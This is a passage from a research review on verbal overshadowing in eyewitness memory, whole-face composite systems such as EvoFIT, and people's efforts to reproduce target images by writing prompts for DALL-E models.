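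The error weakens this part of Reddy's argument. Someone who types "show me the outlier in the top right" is describing a chart that is still on the screen. That description comes even earlier than the immediate ones in the replication, and the user can look at the chart again afterwards. Reddy's claim that the sentence conveys less than the chart is stronger. That loss of information would be a problem even if describing things never harmed anyone's memory.

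### Worse memory or more caution

People who have described the robber may fail to pick him out of a lineup because they remember him less well or because they have become more cautious about picking anyone. To tell which, researchers also need lineups without him, so they can see how often people pick an innocent man.

Describers in the 2014 replication seemed to err out of caution. They said more often that the robber wasn't there, but they didn't pick the wrong man more often. Schooler recalls that both kinds of error increased by similar amounts in the first two 1990 experiments. In another of the 1990 experiments, which used photographs instead of the film, people couldn't reject the lineup, so greater caution can't explain why describers still did worse.

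Protzko and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out everyone who had rejected the lineup. Among people who waited 20 minutes, wrote for five minutes and then picked someone, 39% of controls and 39% of describers were right. They interpreted this as a pure effect of caution.

That reading is premature, because caution changes which witnesses are left in the comparison. A cautious witness picks someone only when a face seems very familiar, so her picks should be right more often than an eager witness's. In the signal detection model described earlier, with a d′ of 1.5, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the share of picks that are correct from about 62% to 70%. If describers are more cautious than controls but their picks are no more accurate, some loss of memory may be cancelling the benefit of their caution.

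Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes used the 1990 film and photographs but showed about half of the participants a lineup without the robber. Two of their four experiments used lineups of six, and the other two used showups, in which the witness sees a single photograph and says whether it is the culprit. For the lineups, they estimated how often people would pick an innocent suspect by dividing the picks from robber-absent lineups by six.

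| Test, and when people described the robber | Controls who picked the robber | Describers who picked the robber | Controls who picked an innocent suspect | Describers who picked an innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup, at once | 49% | 52% | 11% | 9% |
| Lineup, after 20 minutes | 62% | 38% | 9% | 7% |
| Showup, at once | 65% | 57% | 29% | 18% |
| Showup, after 20 minutes | 68% | 43% | 25% | 17% |

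Describers picked fewer innocent people in every experiment, so describing did make people more cautious. The question is whether it did anything else.

With showups, the answer takes only a short calculation. If H is the share of people who correctly pick the robber and F is the share who wrongly pick an innocent man, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. When people described the robber at once, d′ comes to 0.94 for controls and 1.09 for describers. Their lower rate of correct picks, 57% against 65%, was therefore just caution. When they described him after 20 minutes, d′ was 1.14 for controls and 0.78 for describers. They had become more cautious and also worse at telling the robber from someone else.

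Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes used a fuller method that also works for lineups. Participants rated their confidence, and a slightly more cautious person wouldn't have made the picks that got low ratings. The ratings therefore show how each group would have done at several levels of caution. Plotting correct picks against false ones at each level gives a curve, and the area under it measures discriminability. The two groups' areas didn't differ significantly in either experiment with an immediate description. Describers had significantly smaller areas in both experiments with a late description, though an alternative test of the late showups was borderline.

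So a late description damaged recognition, while an early one mostly made people more careful. The comparison between early and late is weaker than the comparison within each experiment, because nobody randomly assigned participants to a time. The lineup experiments also drew on different populations, with students in California for the early description and both students and online volunteers for the late one. But the two showup experiments used the same pool of students and showed the same difference between early and late descriptions.

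Describing the face also did little to make confident identifications less accurate. In the lineup experiment with the late description, 95% of highly confident identifications by controls and 91% of those by describers were of the guilty man, a difference that wasn't significant. In the matching showup experiment, both figures were 87%. Describers made fewer highly confident identifications, but a court could trust them about as much. The obvious lesson for police is to take the description as early as possible.

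### Do the words replace the image?

The oldest explanation is that the words interfere with memory of the image. A witness who has written "dark hair, broad face, moustache" now remembers both the man and her description, and at the lineup she partly looks for someone who fits the description. Psychologists call this recoding interference. It should be worst for people who can perceive much more than they can describe.

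*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) describes an experiment by Melcher and Schooler that supports that prediction. People tasted a wine, either described it or did something else, and then tried to pick out the same wine from among others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in people who drank wine regularly but had no training. Experts had the vocabulary for what they tasted, while people who didn't drink wine lacked the vocabulary but also noticed little to describe.

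These groups differed in more than their vocabulary, so Melcher and Schooler later trained their own participants on mushrooms. Some learned to tell mushrooms apart by eye, and others learned concepts they could put into words. Describing a mushroom then tended to harm recognition in the first group and help it in the second. In this report's terms, describing a target does the most harm when the tacit part is large and the articulable part is small.

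Pressing people for detail makes overshadowing worse. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001), in *The influence of retrieval processes in verbal overshadowing*, made some participants fill 25 lines with description even if they felt they were guessing. This group showed the strongest overshadowing, probably because they invented details and then looked for them in the lineup. The harm persisted after a delay, and even when the researchers told people to distinguish what they had seen from what they had written. Finger and Pezdek also found that a longer, more demanding interview produced more incorrect details, and that people who gave more incorrect details did worse at the lineup.

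Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes offer a version of this account that would explain the timing. Soon after the film, people mention features that set the robber apart, such as his chin and cheeks. After 20 minutes, more of what they write would fit every man in the lineup, and relying on such a description doesn't help them pick out the robber.

To test this, they gave 128 students who hadn't seen the film one description each and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Nine of the 63 who read an immediate description succeeded (14%), compared with two of the 65 who read a late one (3%). Random guessing would succeed about 13% of the time.

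The difference fits their explanation, but the low numbers are more striking. Even an early description, written by someone who had just watched the man rob a bank, was about as useful to a stranger as no description at all. Yet in the comparable lineup experiment, about half of the people who wrote such descriptions could pick him out themselves. Similarly, people could seldom match Kempen's composites to the right lineup, although those who made the composites often recognised the target. For a feedback loop, this limit on what words convey is a bigger problem than any damage that putting a face into words does to memory.

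In *The Face Recall and Face Recognition*, Fazlić and Deljkić (2025) showed the robbery film to 99 students in Sarajevo, who then all described the robber in writing. The descriptions averaged 35 words. Almost everyone gave the robber's sex, and 90% mentioned his hair, but only 14% mentioned his nose, 2% his jaw, and none his teeth. Even so, just over half of the students picked him from the lineup.

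Their study had no control group, so it can't measure overshadowing. Its results are still a problem for recoding interference. If people choose wrongly at the lineup because they rely on a bad description, those who wrote better descriptions should choose correctly more often. But students who picked the robber had given an average of 7.1 correct details and 10.6 incorrect ones, against 8.2 and 10.4 for students who missed him. Neither difference was significant. Chin and Schooler list four earlier studies that also failed to find a link.

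In one experiment that Chin and Schooler review, participants saw a man's face and a woman's, and describing either one impaired recognition of both. In another, describing a car impaired recognition of a face. These results are a further difficulty for the idea that a description replaces the image of a face or supplies false details about it, since a description of a car can't do either.

Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) argue in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing* that the original image survives alongside the verbal version and competes with it. They cite a 1990 experiment in which describing the image did less harm when people had to answer quickly, as if the image came to mind before the words. If the two coexist, the right question or picture might still bring back the original image.

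### Or does describing change how people look?

The main rival explanation is that describing a face impairs how people use their memory of it, not the memory itself. We recognise a face mostly by how its parts fit together, but we describe it part by part because we have words for noses and chins and few for their arrangement. After five minutes of thinking about individual features, a witness may keep focusing on them when the lineup appears, which researchers call a processing shift.

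It explains why describing one face can harm recognition of another, since the habit carries over to whatever the person looks at next. It would also explain why overshadowing sometimes wears off. Finger found that listening to music or doing a maze before the lineup removed the effect, perhaps because these activities let people return to their usual way of looking.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which nobody described the robber. Macrae and Lewis used the robbery film, but instead of describing him, participants named letters. They saw large letters made up of small ones, such as a big S built from little j's, and some named the large letters while others named the small ones. According to Chin and Schooler, those who named the large letters then picked the robber more often than controls did, and those who named the small letters picked him less often. Attending to parts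 was enough to make recognition worse.

This still doesn't show that describing a face has the same effect as naming small letters. Chin and Schooler admit that hardly anyone had measured the shift directly, for example by checking whether people notice the small letters more after describing a face. The later evidence on timing also fits the theory poorly. If the theory is right, five minutes of describing should make people attend to features whether they describe the face early or late, and a short puzzle should help them recover. But in Protzko and colleagues' study, people who did five minutes of puzzles after describing the robber lost about as much accuracy as those who went straight to the lineup.

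In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky proposed a third explanation, that describing a face makes people more cautious about picking anyone from a lineup. People notice how little they can say about the face and conclude that their memory is poor. Kempen's composite builders seem to have done something similar. Clare and Lewandowsky found that describers did better than controls when the culprit was absent from the lineup, and that describing the face did no harm when everyone had to pick somebody. Other researchers have found overshadowing even with a forced choice, so caution can't be the only cause.

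Chin and Schooler expect different causes to operate in different situations, and the later evidence fits that view better than it fits any one theory. The remedy depends on the cause. A witness who has become cautious needs encouragement to choose, while one who is focusing on features may only need a break. A witness who is looking for details she invented is harder to help, and it would have been better not to press her for them.

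### Jams, courses and posters

Researchers can check a description of a face against a photograph, but for tastes they had to find some other standard of what people really prefer. Their conclusions depend on whether that standard is a good one.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, gave 49 students several brands of strawberry jam to taste, which expert tasters had already rated for a consumer magazine. (This is Timothy Wilson, not the Wilson of the lineup experiments.) Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The others rated the jams without analysing their reasons. The students who had analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than the others did.

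In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses, and expert opinion was again the standard. Some students analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons led students to rely on poor criteria, while rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike, because almost any course has something in its favour.

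The explanation for the jams resembles the one for faces. A student who has to say why she likes a jam looks for something she can name, such as the size of the lumps, though her liking may depend on a balance of sweetness and acidity that she has no words for. Once she has written about the lumps, she rates the jam partly on them. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* summarises the conclusion as a focus on reasons that are noticeable but ultimately irrelevant.

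Experts' ratings are a weak measure of what each student wanted, however. A student who loves very sweet jam isn't wrong just because a panel prefers a sharper one. Even the students who simply tasted the jams agreed with the experts only partly. The correlation was 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement), according to Jonah Lehrer's account as retold in Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. The experts' ratings therefore account for about 30% of the variation in these students' ratings, and the rest must include a good deal of personal taste. The study shows that giving reasons changed what the students said they liked. Calling that change a mistake assumes that people's first reactions are closer to what they really want and that experts share those reactions.

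Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) recognised this objection, accepting that preferences formed after reflection might be better informed and less impulsive, and so might be an improvement. Their experiment judged choices by a standard closer to the person's own, which was later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home from a selection of art prints and humorous posters. Those who had first thought about their reasons were more likely to take a humorous one. About three weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students.

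In this study, the person judging the poster also has to live with it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues suggest that giving reasons changed the students' attitudes only temporarily. It may be easier to explain what is funny about a picture of a cat than what is beautiful about a Monet, so the cat appealed more to students while they were putting their preferences into words. Their original feelings returned later, when they had already chosen the cat.

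Later satisfaction isn't quite the same as the target either. Analysing a choice might make people more critical of whatever they take home. Humorous posters may also become tiresome sooner than paintings, so students who chose them would have been less happy whatever their reasons. A clean test would give some of the students who analysed their reasons the poster they had liked best beforehand. If they were as satisfied as the controls, the changed choice would explain the other students' lower satisfaction. Otherwise, the analysis itself would have reduced their enjoyment.

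The size of these effects is also uncertain. Forty-nine students is a small sample, and the replication of the robbery experiment shows how much an early result can shrink. Schooler reports that in his later work on how talking affects problem solving, analogies, and memory for music and maps, he also found effects more easily at first than in later attempts. It seems reasonable to believe that giving reasons can change a preference in a way the person regrets, but not that it usually does, or that every preference is better left unexamined.

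### How well people know their own reasons

The jam and poster studies grew out of an older argument about why people give bad reasons for their judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people know what they feel but have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind those judgments, so they work out the reasons much as an observer would, by looking for a plausible cause.

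In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to choose the ones on the right. When Nisbett and Wilson asked why, the shoppers talked about the stockings and never mentioned their position. When the researchers suggested position as a reason, almost everyone denied it could have mattered.

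The shoppers sincerely gave clear answers that were wrong. A witness who can't describe a nose knows that her description is missing something, but the shoppers had no reason to doubt their explanations. A feedback system that asks people why they prefer one draft to another can therefore collect fluent reasons that had no part in the preference.

How often this happens is less clear. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later objected that Nisbett and Wilson's notion of a mental "process" was vague and that it is hard to design a decisive test of whether people have access to one. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far. People often know why they did something. For example, someone who says they rejected a condolence letter because it got the dead man's name wrong has given the real reason, and the system should act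 on it.

The evidence favours asking for reasons after a choice over not asking for them at all. In both the jam study and the poster study, people thought about their reasons before they rated or chose anything, so the reasons could alter the answer. If a system records the choice before asking for an explanation, the explanation can't change that choice, but it can still change the next one. This is a problem for any loop that asks for reasons in every round.

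## Choosing whole faces instead of features

People can give feedback without giving reasons or even a description. With a whole-face system such as EFIT-V, the witness only has to pick faces. The question here is whether this produces a better picture. How building a picture affects the witness's choice at a later lineup is a separate question, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

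Researchers judge the picture by whether people who know the target can name it. Frowd (2021), in *Forensic Facial Composites*, describes the usual procedure. A volunteer studies an unfamiliar face, such as a footballer's, and later builds a composite with a trained operator who hasn't seen the face. Football fans then try to name the composite, and the naming rate is the share of their attempts that are correct. The test reflects police use, where a composite works when someone who knows the culprit recognises him. Frowd helped develop EvoFIT, the most thoroughly tested whole-face system, and took part in most of the research on it.

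### Why faces built from parts come out badly

*A decade of evolving composite techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) reports that people correctly name composites from feature-based systems about 20% of the time when the witness builds them within a few hours of seeing the face, and about 5% of the time or less when the witness builds them after two days. In one experiment with a two-day wait, 100 attempts to name composites made with E-FIT produced no correct names. Real witnesses usually wait a day or two, so the lower figure is more realistic.

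One reason is that witnesses recall very little. Frowd, Portch and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Whole-Face Procedures for the Construction and Naming*, cite a finding that people give only four or five details about a person even when describing them immediately. They give fewer after an hour, and fewer still after a day. The operator of a feature-based system uses the description to decide which noses and mouths to show, so a thin description limits the rest of the process.

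People also see faces as wholes. They recognise a nose more accurately in a complete face than on its own, which is why modern feature-based systems show each part within a whole face. But the witness still has to work out which part is wrong. In *EvoFIT*, Frowd, Hancock and Carson (2004) point out that if you change the nose in a picture, an observer may notice a change without knowing what it is.

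A less obvious reason is that the witness and the person who might name the culprit look at different parts of the face. People rely heavily on hair, ears and face shape when a face is unfamiliar, and more on the eyes, nose and mouth when they know the person. The witness therefore tends to get the hair right, while the culprit's neighbour needs accurate eyes, nose and mouth to recognise him. The witness can be satisfied with a picture that matches everything she noticed, even if it doesn't help anyone else identify the culprit.

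### Searching a space of faces

EvoFIT needs a way to generate faces before any witness arrives. For the 2004 version, the developers took 72 photographs of young white men and marked 240 points on each, such as the corners of the eyes. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which the items in a set differ. It turns the photographs into an average face and a list of variations, each of which affects the whole face. One might make the face wider and another might make it look older. Every face the system can make has the form

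face = average + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₇₁v₇₁,

where the v's are the variations and the c's are numbers that say how much of each to add. EvoFIT does this separately for shape and for texture, which covers colouring and shading. The set of all possible faces is called a face space, and each face is a point in it.

EvoFIT has the witness choose faces instead of giving her a slider for each number. Most of the variations have no obvious name, and with sliders she would again have to work out what was wrong with the picture.

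1. The witness picks a hairstyle, which the software puts on every face.
2. The software draws random numbers and shows 18 faces. She picks about six with the closest shape, then about six with the closest texture, and finally the best combination of the two.
3. The software breeds new faces from her picks. Each new face gets some of its numbers from one parent and some from another, and the best face is a parent twice as often as the others.
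4. Mutation replaces each number with a random one with a probability of 0.1, or about 7 numbers in 71.
5. The best face also goes into the next array unchanged, so that breeding can't lose it.
6. The witness picks again, and the rounds continue until she accepts a likeness.
7. She can then adjust the result, for example by moving the eyes closer together.

Later versions have only two rounds of breeding, followed by sliders for overall qualities such as age, weight and masculinity. The whole process takes about an hour.

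The developers chose the mutation rate and other settings by simulation, with a program in place of the witness picking the faces whose pixels were closest to a known target. The program was a weak substitute because its pixel measure had a correlation of only −0.31 with people's ratings of likeness, and so accounted for about 10% of the variation in those ratings. Settings tuned to this program may therefore not be the best ones for a person.

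### One round with four numbers

Suppose a face has only four numbers and the target is (2, −1, 1, 3). The witness doesn't know these numbers, but she can tell which faces look closer to the target. A face's distance from the target is the sum of the differences between their numbers, so a perfect match has a distance of 0. The first array has six random faces.

| Face | Numbers | Distance from the target |
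|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, −1, 1) | 5 |
| B | (−1, −1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| C | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 7 |
| D | (−2, 2, 0, 0) | 11 |
| E | (0, 2, −2, −1) | 12 |
| F | (−1, 1, −1, −2) | 12 |

The witness picks A, B and C, and says A is the best. A therefore fills half of the places for parents, and B and C fill a quarter each.

Suppose A and B breed, and a coin toss decides which parent supplies each number. There are 16 possible children, and their average distance from the target is 5.5, halfway between the parents' distances. Breeding alone therefore brings the faces no closer on average. But the children's distances range from 2 to 9, and five of the 16 are closer than A. If the next array contains A and five children bred this way, there is about an 85% chance that at least one is closer than A, and the improvement comes when the witness picks it.

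The best possible child is (2, −1, 1, 1), which combines the first and last numbers of A with the middle two of B. The witness never had to say which parts of A and B were right. In the earlier toy example, a face the user picked for its eyes could also have the wrong chin. Breeding gives her a later chance to pick those eyes with a different chin.

No child of A and B can get closer than a distance of 2, because neither parent has a last number above 1. Only mutation can supply a higher one. A mutation that changes the best child's last number to 2 reduces the distance to 1. If the number changes to −1 instead, the distance rises to 4, and the witness should pass over the result.

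### Hiding the hair

Replacing descriptions with choices was not enough to make good composites. In the first experiment by Frowd and colleagues in 2004, people built celebrities' faces from memory, and the naming rate was 10% for EvoFIT and 17% for E-FIT. EvoFIT did poorly partly because its face space came from photographs of young men. The celebrities were 47 on average, but people judged the EvoFIT composites to be about 32. Two further experiments used younger targets, whom the builders didn't know, and a two-day wait. EvoFIT then did better than the feature-based systems, but its naming rates were still only 4% and 9%.

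The 18 faces in an array all had the same hair, which made them look alike and hard to choose between. The hair also drew the witness's attention away from the features that other people would need to recognize the face. The developers first blurred the hair, ears and neck in the arrays and added the sliders for age and other overall qualities. Naming after two days reached about 25%, compared with 11% for an earlier version.

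In *Whole-face procedures for recovering facial images from memory*, Frowd, Skelton and colleagues then tried leaving out the hair altogether until the end. Naming doubled, from 23% with blurred hair to 46% without it. They had expected a little blurred hair to help by giving the features some context.

In both versions the witness chose between faces, so the gain came from what she could see of them. The toy example assumed that the options vary in the parts that matter, but the person also has to look at those parts. Oddly, a system built on the idea that people see faces as wholes works best when it hides part of the face.

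### How large is EvoFIT's advantage?

In 2015, Frowd and colleagues combined 6,464 attempts to name composites from 23 studies. After adjusting for the interview, the delay and other differences, they found that the odds of a correct name were 7.4 times as high for EvoFIT as for feature-based systems (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 9.3), and 4.6 times as high as for artists' sketches.

Their adjusted naming rates are 56% for EvoFIT, 22% for sketches and 15% for feature-based systems. The 56% is higher than any EvoFIT result they list after a wait of a day or more, probably because the adjustment averages over short delays that EvoFIT studies rarely used. A simpler calculation is to average the listed results with an ordinary interview and a wait of one or two days.

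| System | Number of results | Average naming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based (E-FIT and PRO-fit) | 8 | 3% |
| Artist's sketch | 3 | 12% |
| EvoFIT with blurred hair | 9 | 23% |
| EvoFIT with hair added last | 5 | 41% |

The comparison slightly favours EvoFIT, because all the feature-based composites were made after a two-day delay and most of the EvoFIT ones after one day. But the two EvoFIT results with a two-day delay were 22% and 24%, so the delay explains little of the gap. Only one study tested the two kinds of system side by side, using snooker players as targets. The naming rates were 22% for EvoFIT and 4% for the feature-based system.

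The results don't show that whole-face systems are better in general. EFIT-V, the other main system used by police, had too little data for the analysis. In the one suitable study, its naming rate was 20% after a short wait, about what a feature-based system achieves. This may be because EFIT-V showed complete faces with the hair in place. Frowd notes that operators of its successor, EFIT-6, tend to start with individual features and use breeding later, if at all.

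All 23 studies came from four British universities, and Frowd has worked at three of them. Including unpublished studies reduces the risk of counting only the successes, but it doesn't make the researchers independent. A comparison by a laboratory with no stake in either system would add more than another study by the same group.

In the first police trials of EvoFIT, 23% of cases led to the arrest of the person named from the composite. In a later trial, with the hair hidden, 60% did. These results seem to support EvoFIT, but they are hard to interpret because neither has a comparison group. An arrest also doesn't show that the picture looked like the culprit, and even the wrongful arrest of Kirk Bloodsworth would have counted as a success.

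### Describing the face, then judging its character

The other large improvement came from an interview before the witness builds a face. In an ordinary interview, she pictures the scene and describes the face in as much detail as she can without guessing. The holistic interview adds about five minutes, in which she thinks silently about the person's character for one minute, then rates the face as low, medium or high on seven qualities, such as intelligence, friendliness and arrogance.

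In the 2015 analysis, the holistic interview gave a higher naming rate than the other interview in all seven comparisons. The adjusted naming rates were 37% and 19%, so a correct name was about twice as likely after the holistic interview. The combined odds ratio was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.1). Later papers treat this odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities when they describe composites as 2.5 times as likely to be named.

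The interval is probably too narrow. When Frowd and colleagues allowed the effect to differ between studies, the ratio was 2.4 and the interval widened to between 1.4 and 4.0. The naming rates give a separate ratio for each study, and six of the seven fall between 1.8 and 2.3. The other is 7.4 and comes from the original 2008 study, in which naming rose from 9% to 41%. It was also the only study to use a feature-based system; five used EvoFIT and one used sketches. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence of how the interview affects feature-based composites.

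The 2025 experiment by Frowd and colleagues tested this with PRO-fit, a feature-based system. The 96 builders each watched a short scene from the soap opera EastEnders. Half of them knew they would build a face, and the other half expected questions about the conversation. All the builders came back after either three to four hours or two days, had one of the two interviews, and built a composite. Then 48 regular viewers of the programme tried to name the composites, looking at them first from the front and then from the side. Looking at a picture from the side makes the face seem long and thin, which may hide errors in the spacing of the features.

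| Wait before building | View | Named after the ordinary interview | Named after the holistic interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 hours | Front | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 3–4 hours | Side | 9.9% | 21.3% |
| 2 days | Front | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| 2 days | Side | 12.0% | 10.1% |

The holistic interview had no significant effect overall. It helped only when people built the face on the same day and viewers saw it from the side. That result is fragile because it was barely significant in one of the two analyses (p = 0.049) and was one of four comparisons between the interviews. The researchers had expected the interview to help after two days as well. Several police forces told them that only about 10% of witnesses build a composite on the day of the crime, so the benefit would be rare in practice even if it is real.

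The experiment also did not show the usual effect of delay. After the ordinary interview, viewers named 12% of the same-day composites from the front and 11% of those made two days later, instead of the expected 20% and 5%. The test may have been harder than most because the scenes showed people moving and talking, and the viewers knew that some of the composites were of strangers.

The evidence for using the holistic interview with EvoFIT is more consistent. In the 2013 experiment by Frowd and colleagues, 40 people built composites after about a day. When the software hid the hair until the end, the holistic interview raised naming from 37% to 54% when viewers saw the composites from the front, and from 46% to 74% when they saw them from the side. Police should not expect the 74% rate in practice, because the experimenter told viewers that all the composites showed EastEnders characters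 and encouraged them to guess, and viewers always saw the side view after they had already tried to name the composites from the front.

### What the words were for

The holistic interview involves more talking than the ordinary one, yet it seems to produce better pictures. This can be true even if words are the weak point of a composite, because the extra words don't have to convey any information about the face. Operators don't translate a judgment like "high arrogance" into facial features, and Frowd and colleagues say that the choice of qualities doesn't seem to matter. With EvoFIT, the witness doesn't even have to describe the face before choosing among faces.

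The interview probably works by changing how the witness looks at faces. Frowd and colleagues suggest that describing the face brings its features to mind, and that judging its character then leads her to consider them together, as she must when she picks from an array. The description seems to help, since in an earlier experiment people who judged the face's character without describing it first made worse composites than people who only described it.

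This also fits the processing-shift explanation of verbal overshadowing, since a few questions about character may undo the shift. But these experiments measured only the finished pictures, so they can't show how the builders were looking at the faces.

Another experiment Frowd describes suggests that even a feature-based system can work if the interview matches the task. People used such a system to build the eyes, nose and mouth first and added the hair later. The naming rate was 7% after the ordinary interview and 79% after the holistic one. The difference is surprisingly large, especially since the holistic interview did not improve two-day composites in the 2025 experiment, where builders worked on the complete face throughout. Until other researchers replicate the 79% result, it is better evidence that the order of the steps matters than of how well such composites usually work.

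Words in a feedback loop can therefore convey information about the target, which they do badly for faces, or prepare a person to recognise it. Someone choosing between letters of condolence might choose better after spending a minute remembering the dead man, even if the system writing the letters never received those memories. This is a guess based on research on faces, but it would be easy to test.

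### The same search with image generators

Neural networks later replaced the hand-marked photographs. These networks turn a list of numbers into a picture, and similar lists usually give similar pictures. The set of possible lists, called the latent space, serves the same purpose as EvoFIT's face space, but the network learns it from examples.

Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018), in *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity*, trained such a generator on 3,353 portraits and searched it with groups of ten people. In each round, the software made small random changes to a starting face, and everyone ranked the results by how much they resembled the target. The next starting face was

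θ_next = θ + (α/nσ)(F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ),

where θ is the current list of numbers, ε is the random change that produced each of the n faces, and F is the face's score from the rankings. The constant σ is the typical size of the changes, and α sets how far the search moves. Changes that people liked pull the next face in their direction. The targets included Barack Obama and "a young boy with red hair". A phrase like the second is all articulable part, with no particular face behind it, so the search couldn't show whether the method recovers what people can't describe. The researchers didn't measure likeness either.

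In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018), 16 volunteers tried to recreate a shoe and a face by picking from 20 images at a time. They had a picture of the target to work from, so they didn't have to remember it. They rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for the shoe but only 2.2 for the face. Showing people whole faces evidently doesn't stop them from thinking about separate features. More than half of the volunteers looked for individual traits, such as the right hairstyle in one image and the right profile in another, and hoped that breeding would combine them.

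The volunteers also wanted a way to keep their best image, since mutation could spoil it. *CG-GAN* (Zaltron, Zurlo and Risi, 2020) added locks, so a user who was happy with the beard could keep it while changing the eyes. Locks address the problem in the earlier toy example, where the generator redrew everything each time. Evaluators picked the right face from a set of five 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, only seven evaluations were made per composite, the people building the composites could see the target throughout, and the same generator had made the targets, so it could produce every one of them.

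A more recent system, *IdentiFace* (2026), returns to verbal descriptions and individual features. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The user marks a region of the face and types what should change there, and the model redraws that region and blends it with the rest. This imitates how a witness works with a police artist. Editing one region at a time prevents a correction to the nose from spoiling the chin, but the user has to know that the nose is the problem. A witness who only feels that the face is wrong would still need something like EvoFIT's arrays.

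### Long searches and missing faces

Choosing faces is tiring, and doing more of it doesn't seem to help. In two of the 2004 experiments, Frowd and colleagues found no significant link between the number of rounds and the naming rate, and they suspected that most of the useful progress came early. Frowd later mentioned preliminary data in which people who saw fewer arrays made better composites.

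If long searches often drifted away from a good likeness, some of the earlier faces should be easier to recognise than the final one. The 2004 study provides a rough test, because 18 more people saw the best face from every round as well as the finished composite. Naming rose only from 10.1% to 11.5%, even though the extra pictures gave people more chances to recognise the face. For the footballer Michael Owen it rose from 18% to 50%, so a search may occasionally produce a good likeness and then drift away from it. But most of these searches seem to have stalled without producing one.

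A search can stall if the first array of faces lacks something the person needs, because only a lucky mutation can then introduce it. Bontrager and colleagues' system adds two completely new faces in every round for this reason. The EvoFIT developers suggested running several short searches from different starting points and combining the results. Averaging independent attempts does work when they come from different witnesses. In an experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues that Frowd describes, a blend of four people's composites was named 28% of the time, compared with 22% for the best single composite. Each person made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

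Averaging can't remove a mistake that the generator makes for everyone. Zaltron and colleagues point out that if nobody in the training photographs has a scar, the generator will probably never produce one. A witness can't show that the culprit had a scar by choosing among unscarred faces, so she would have to mention it. Even when people built composites with the early EvoFIT system while looking at the target's photograph, the naming rate was only 25%, so poor memory can't have been the system's only problem.

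## Reproducing a picture by writing prompts

Someone who types instructions to an image generator can easily ask for a scar, but she will have more trouble correcting details she can see but can't easily describe, because she has to put every correction into words. Researchers can give people a picture to copy and measure how close their repeated prompts get to it.

### Ten attempts at the same image

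*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered online experiment from December 2023 using text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written instruction called a prompt. Each person saw one of 15 images, such as a woman in a surgical mask holding a basket of groceries, and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it. The image stayed on the screen throughout. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best copy was in the top 20% earned another $8. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

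The researchers randomly gave people DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting each prompt before it reached the image model. People didn't know which version they had. None of the versions had any memory of earlier attempts, so someone who wanted to keep the red basket had to ask for it again.

To score the copies, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. If a and b are the lists for the target and the copy, their similarity is

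cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |a| is the square root of a · a. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and identical lists score 1. One prompt can produce many images, so the researchers generated ten per prompt and averaged their scores, which kept a single lucky image from making a poor prompt look good.

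CLIP was trained on images paired with text, so its score probably gives more weight to things a caption would mention. Two pictures of a masked woman with a red basket may score as very similar even if the women have different faces and poses. The score would then be weakest on the tacit part of the target. As a check, the researchers repeated their analyses with DreamSim, a measure designed to agree better with people's judgments of visual similarity.

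People got closer to the target on both measures, but slowly. With DALL-E 3, the fitted trends imply that similarity to the target rose by about 0.23 standard deviations on CLIP and 0.41 on DreamSim between the first and tenth attempts. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average tenth attempt would score higher than about 59% of first attempts on CLIP and 66% on DreamSim. With DALL-E 2, the gains were only 0.12 and 0.24 standard deviations. The trends may understate what people could do, since the bonus depended on their single best image, which gave them a reason to experiment.

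Second attempts were worse on average than first ones. Many people had written their second prompt as a correction to the first, which the model no longer had.

So people can get closer to a target picture by writing successive prompts. But participants didn't have to remember the target, which was on the screen, or decide what they wanted, because the researchers had chosen the picture. The experiment tests only whether people can describe a picture in words and whether the model can draw what they describe.

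### Better prompts or a better model

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on CLIP (about 0.19 standard deviations) than people using DALL-E 2, averaged over the ten attempts. Some of that advantage could come from the model and some from the prompts people learned to write for it. Jahani and colleagues separated the two effects after the experiment by running each group's prompts on both models.

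| Prompts written for | Model that drew the images | Similarity, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |

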